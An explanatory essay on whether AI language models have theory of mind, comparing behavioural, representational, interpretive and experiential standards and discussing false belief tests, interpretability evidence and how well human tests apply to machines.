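Researchers disagree about whether current AI systems have theory of mind. Because language models passed false belief tests, Kosinski thought they had it. Ullman, quoted in *Understanding Large Language Models*, thought that what these models contain is "probably not Theory-of-Mind". According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), most authors are sceptical. What an assistant infers about a user can help or harm her whether or not the ability is called theory of mind.

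They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what it means to have the ability. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. There are four main standards:

- **Behavioural:** the system performs flexibly across tasks that involve other people's mental states.
- **Representational:** it computes with internal states that stand for other people's mental states.
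- **Interpretive:** people can predict it best by treating it as if it had the ability.
- **Experiential:** it has feelings of its own, without which it could not understand anyone else's.

### Performing flexibly across tasks

Kosinski judged models by their behaviour. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that in the published version of his study, GPT-4 solved 75% of the false belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

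We already judge each other by behaviour. Nobody can see a child's thoughts about Sally's marble, so psychologists go by where the child points, and it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. Behaviour is also what matters to users. The user with the missing slides needs an assistant that takes account of what she doesn't know, and how it does so matters little to her. Riemer and colleagues hold a stricter version of this standard, which requires a system to adapt to others as well as predict them.

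A system can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to detect. In the mirror test, a researcher puts a red mark on a child's forehead and shows the child a mirror. A child who touches their own forehead instead of the reflection presumably recognises themselves. Hu, Sosa and Ullman imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that wouldn't make the test useless for children.

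Some programs have passed tests of theory of mind by learning patterns in behaviour. In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) point out that the program ToMnet learned only from how agents behaved, and they think psychologists would say it reads behaviour rather than attributing mental states. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes a program that learned statistical patterns from human games of Coloured Trails, a negotiation game. It did about as well as a program that explicitly reasoned about its opponent's thinking.

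Someone who accepts the behavioural standard can reply that these systems aren't flexible. The robot would also touch its forehead if it detected a red dot on a wall, and ToMnet works only in its small grid. A wide range of unfamiliar tests would expose most tricks of this kind.

Developers can train a model on the questions it fails, a practice Hu, Sosa and Ullman call "training away". They compare it to a multiplication program that looks up answers in a table and adds an entry after each mistake. The program's score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply. They recommend testing open models, because researchers can keep a fixed copy.

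Current models are far more flexible than ToMnet, but their performance is uneven. GPT-5 did better than people in a game against opponents that reason, but did badly on stories that depend on what a character can see. By the behavioural standard, current models have a partial theory of mind.

### Computing with states that stand for other minds

Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Van der Meulen and colleagues give the example of opening a door for a colleague, which someone might do after working out what the colleague wants, or out of habit. By the representational standard, opening it out of habit doesn't involve theory of mind.

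Hu, Sosa and Ullman put the distinction in symbols. A person observes an action *A* and infers a mental state *M*, while a model observes the same action and infers *M′*:

M = f(A)

M′ = f′(A)

Researchers can ask whether a model's conclusions match a person's (M = M′) or whether its computations do (f = f′). If the computations match, so will the conclusions, whatever the action. But matching conclusions don't guarantee matching computations, because two different computations can give the same answer to every question in a test and different answers to the next one. Most claims that models have theory of mind rest on matching conclusions, and most denials rest on signs that the computations differ, so both sides could be right.

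Hu, Sosa and Ullman prefer to compare computations because nobody could test every social situation, and a system with the right computation should also handle new ones. They recommend tests such as AGENT, in which a model might learn from scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit. The model might then have to predict what a character will do at a barrier with a hole in it. If it has learned that people avoid unnecessary effort, it should predict that the character will go through the hole.

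A machine could meet the representational standard without computing as people do. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, compares this to vision, which insects and vertebrates both have even though they detect light by different mechanisms. A machine might likewise represent beliefs in a way that no human brain does. It would also be hard to show that a machine's computation matched ours, because psychologists still disagree about whether people use a theory, a simulation or a direct link from visible cues to mental states.

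There is good evidence that models represent beliefs in simple stories. When researchers changed the activations that linked characters to drinks, the models' answers changed as they would if the models were looking up those links. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue more broadly that models have genuine internal representations. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of what makes a state represent something, such as carrying information about it or sharing its structure. They consider the evidence about models' dispositions to act to be less decisive.

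*Noosemia* (2025) takes the sceptical view that models simulate theory of mind without the cognitive architecture that produces it in people. This is a reason to doubt that f = f′, but it doesn't rule out a machine that represents beliefs in its own way.

Establishing what an internal state stands for is harder. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching a model's internal features to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers need to ground them in behaviour. Researchers named the "terrified" emotion vector in Claude after the stories they had used to find it, but they needed further tests to learn that it could respond to danger even when the user felt wonderful. Internal evidence can rule out some tricks, but researchers also need to know how the model behaves to interpret that evidence.

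### Treating the system as if it had beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict what a system will do from its physical states, from what it was designed for, or from the beliefs and goals that a rational agent in its place would have. He called the last approach the intentional stance. As Larghi and Datteri explain in *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, it means crediting the system with certain information and goals, then working out the most reasonable thing for it to do. In 1981 Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour this stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

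By Dennett's standard, a system has theory of mind only if some of the beliefs we credit it with are about other people's mental states. We can't practically predict the assistant's reply to the user with the missing slides from its billions of weights, and knowing that it predicts text does little to help. But if we assume that it wants to help and believes she doesn't know about the backup, we can predict that it will mention the backup before telling her to open it. If such predictions keep succeeding, and nothing simpler works as well, the assistant has theory of mind by this standard.

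Philosophers have recently applied this approach to language models. David Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that they have at least "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, which leaves open whether it really believes anything. Keith Frankish also defends the intentional stance for chatbots, but thinks we need to credit them with only one desire, to play the game of human-like conversation. On his view, a chatbot that says it is lonely is making a move in that game.

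Shevlin argues that it is not enough to treat the model as an actor playing a part. We can predict how a stage character will behave because an actor with real intentions is playing the role. If nothing behind the model's role has beliefs or intentions, it is harder to explain why our predictions about the model succeed. Training on human writing explains part of this success, but Shevlin doubts that it fully explains how an assistant keeps a consistent character while it takes in new information and works with others.

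The usual objection to this standard, which DeVita makes in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, is that it leads us to credit artificial systems with too many mental states. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Dennett was willing to credit chess computers with beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are particular internal states with parts that can recombine, so attributing beliefs to a system could make its behaviour easy to predict even if it had none.

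Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess, while a language model can combine information on almost any subject. Shevlin also suggests that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, including how widely someone uses a belief in their reasoning. People with Capgras delusion, for example, believe that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often don't work out what else would follow if this were true.

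Models can fail to use what they infer about a person's knowledge to predict what that person will do. If a model's answer is that Mary doesn't know about the mould in her crisps, someone taking the intentional stance would expect the model to predict that she will pay for them, but GPT-4o often didn't make that prediction.

A system's behaviour can also be easier to predict without attributing beliefs to it. Larghi and Datteri describe a man who asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and hears a Bob Dylan song. He could suppose that the speaker believes he wanted Dylan, or that it processed the sound wrongly. If the speaker plays the right song when he speaks more clearly, the second explanation is more useful. Similarly, Claude's mistake about Adu's flower may be easier to predict from Claude's familiarity with a famous test than from any belief about Adu.

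### Having feelings of one's own

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that AI can't replace human empathy in health care. According to San Francisco State University's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), the researchers consider artificial empathy impossible because AI can't experience emotion, and immoral because people in distress deserve human empathy.

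The psychologist Anat Perry defends a related view in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) sets out two of her arguments. The first is that when people learn that a machine wrote a reply, they stop feeling that anyone shares their pain. The second is that human empathy, unlike a machine's, takes time and effort, so receiving it shows people that they matter to someone.

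Tagesson and Stenseke reply that a parent's empathy has value whatever the child thinks of it, and that attitudes to AI can change. In one experiment they cite, people who believed an AI had caring motives found it more empathetic. This suggests that people could come to value artificial empathy more, but it doesn't show that a machine feels anything. Tagesson and Stenseke think sharing feelings may be beyond AI.

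A machine that feels nothing can't have affective empathy. But Perry's two arguments don't rule out affective theory of mind, because they concern what people value in empathy, not whether an inference about feelings is correct. Tagesson and Stenseke say that AI can already identify emotions to some degree, citing Perry as well as Montemayor and colleagues.

Simulation theory could support the view that affective theory of mind also requires feelings. If people understand fear by simulating it, a machine without feelings lacks the means to understand it that way. In their editors' note, Alon and colleagues similarly say it is unclear whether mentalising can be separated from the emotions and lived experience that produce it in people.

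Simulation theory describes how people mentalise, but a machine might do it another way. A simulation also need not have the property it simulates. For example, Houlihan and colleagues' program predicted how much envy observers would expect a cheated player to feel, but nobody supposes that the program felt envy.

People can also recognise a feeling without sharing it at the time. An experienced nurse can recognise a patient's panic and stay calm. Stuff (2024) compares AI that recognises emotions to psychopathy, although psychologists dispute how well people with psychopathy read feelings. Neither example shows that someone who had never felt anything could recognise feelings, because the nurse has been frightened before and people with psychopathy have emotions of their own.

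A closer comparison comes from people born unable to feel pain. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues found that these people recognised pain in faces about as well as others, but underestimated it in videos of injuries where the victim showed no reaction. Shevlin gives a similar example from mental imagery. People who report having no mental images can still solve problems about rotating objects, though they tend to be slower but more accurate. They apparently do the task another way, and we don't say that they must have images after all.

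Language models learn about fear from millions of descriptions by people who have felt it. Knowing about fear may therefore require that someone has felt it, but not that the model itself has. This secondhand knowledge would probably be least reliable for feelings that people seldom describe or try to hide.

The experiential standard is more plausible if "understanding" fear includes knowing what fear is like. On that view, a machine that had never felt anything could infer that a user was afraid and predict what she would do, yet still not fully understand her. Whether this matters depends on what the machine is used for. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues against looking for one "true" kind of empathy, because different uses need different capabilities. A program that ranks crisis-line callers by urgency has to be accurate, but a widower might want to talk to someone who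 has grieved. No accepted test can show whether a language model feels anything, so anyone applying this standard has to rely partly on what they already believe about machine consciousness.

### Whether to use psychological words at all

Shevlin and Halina see little harm in describing machines with words such as "memory" and "learning". They advise more care with rich psychological terms, such as "agency", "perception" and "theory of mind".

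They give three reasons. First, psychologists have debated for decades whether chimpanzees have theory of mind, so an engineer who applies the term to a program on weaker evidence makes it harder to compare the two. Second, psychological terms have moral and legal associations. Someone who hears that a program has "intrinsic motivation" may assume that it is responsible for its actions. Third, familiar words can hide what is new about a machine. Image recognition systems beat people at many medical tasks but make errors that people never would, and a new term might describe this better than "perception".

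Jessica Hullman (2026), in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, objects to calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning", and warns that a suicidal person may wrongly assume that a fluent chatbot understands their situation. But she thinks it can be unscientific to declare that only humans have beliefs. She sees no non-arbitrary line between systems that have beliefs and systems that are merely convenient to describe as having them. Researchers never observe even a person's beliefs directly, only signs of them, such as the probabilities the person gives when asked.

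Shevlin, who wrote the earlier warning with Halina, now also criticises the claim that a model "just" predicts the next word. An account of a model's arithmetic doesn't by itself rule out beliefs, just as a complete account of someone's neurons wouldn't make it false that she wants lunch. Shevlin finds words such as "belief" and "desire" easier to apply to machines than "pain" or "emotion", because their meaning depends less on a system's inner workings.

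Avoiding psychological words can mislead users too. Someone who hears only that an assistant predicts text may not realise it could work out what they are afraid of and use that to influence them. A careful description would include what the system can do and how researchers know. For example, "It can usually tell when a character in a story holds a false belief" is more informative than either "It has theory of mind" or "It only predicts words."

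### Whether human tests work for machines

Psychologists trust false belief tests partly because children's scores are related to other milestones in their social development. Van der Meulen and colleagues point out that language models have no comparable milestones, so we can't infer from a high score how well a model will deal with people. Gong and colleagues found that techniques which raised test scores did little to improve practical collaboration.

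A pass may also be weaker evidence for a machine than for a child. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that a child understands false beliefs. If children who do would pass with probability 0.9, and those who don't with probability 0.2, then after a pass the probability that this child understands is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82.

A model that has read many versions of the story might pass with probability 0.8 even without the ability, and 0.95 with it. Starting from the same 50%, a pass raises the probability only to

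0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8) = 0.54.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same result can be good evidence about a child and almost no evidence about a model.

Failures can also mislead. Hu, Sosa and Ullman note that people, too, do worse when a story has a transparent bag of popcorn with a misleading label, although models do worse still. Pi and colleagues traced many of the models' failures to missing common sense about transparency. Researchers could check this by asking separately whether someone looking at the bag can see the popcorn. They should also measure how well people do instead of assuming that everyone would pass.

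Turning a puppet show into text creates another problem. A child watching puppets can ignore irrelevant details, but readers expect a writer to mention things for a reason. If the writer mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the transparent bag, a reader may suspect that she has to rely on the label. Some of a model's errors could come from reasonably assuming that such details matter.

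Most tests also make the model an observer, which suits a system that has learned from novels and online discussions. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite work in which models did much worse when they had to follow characters' perspectives through dialogue. At the workshop that Alon and colleagues describe, the psychologist Geoff Bird called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests. Researchers could find out whether a test works for machines by checking whether a model's score predicts how often it misjudges what real users know or feel.

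### The four standards compared

| Standard | Cognitive theory of mind | Affective theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Partial. Strong models do well on many stories and some games, but often fail to use what they infer or to work out what someone can see. | Partial. Models recognise typical feelings in text well, but do worse when feelings depend on what each person knows. There is little evidence from long conversations with real users. |
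| Representational | Good evidence in simple stories, where changing the internal signals changes the answers. There is no proof that models compute as people do. | Some evidence. Models represent emotions and can keep two speakers' emotions apart, but researchers haven't shown that a representation of the user's feelings guides the reply. |
| Interpretive | Often useful for predicting ordinary replies, but unreliable when a model states what someone believes and then ignores it. | Plausible when people describe their feelings or react in typical ways. The case is weaker for hidden or unusual feelings. |
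| Experiential | Not relevant to inferring beliefs, unless having any mental state requires consciousness. | Not necessary for inferring many feelings correctly. If understanding includes knowing what a feeling is like, there is no good evidence that current systems have it. |
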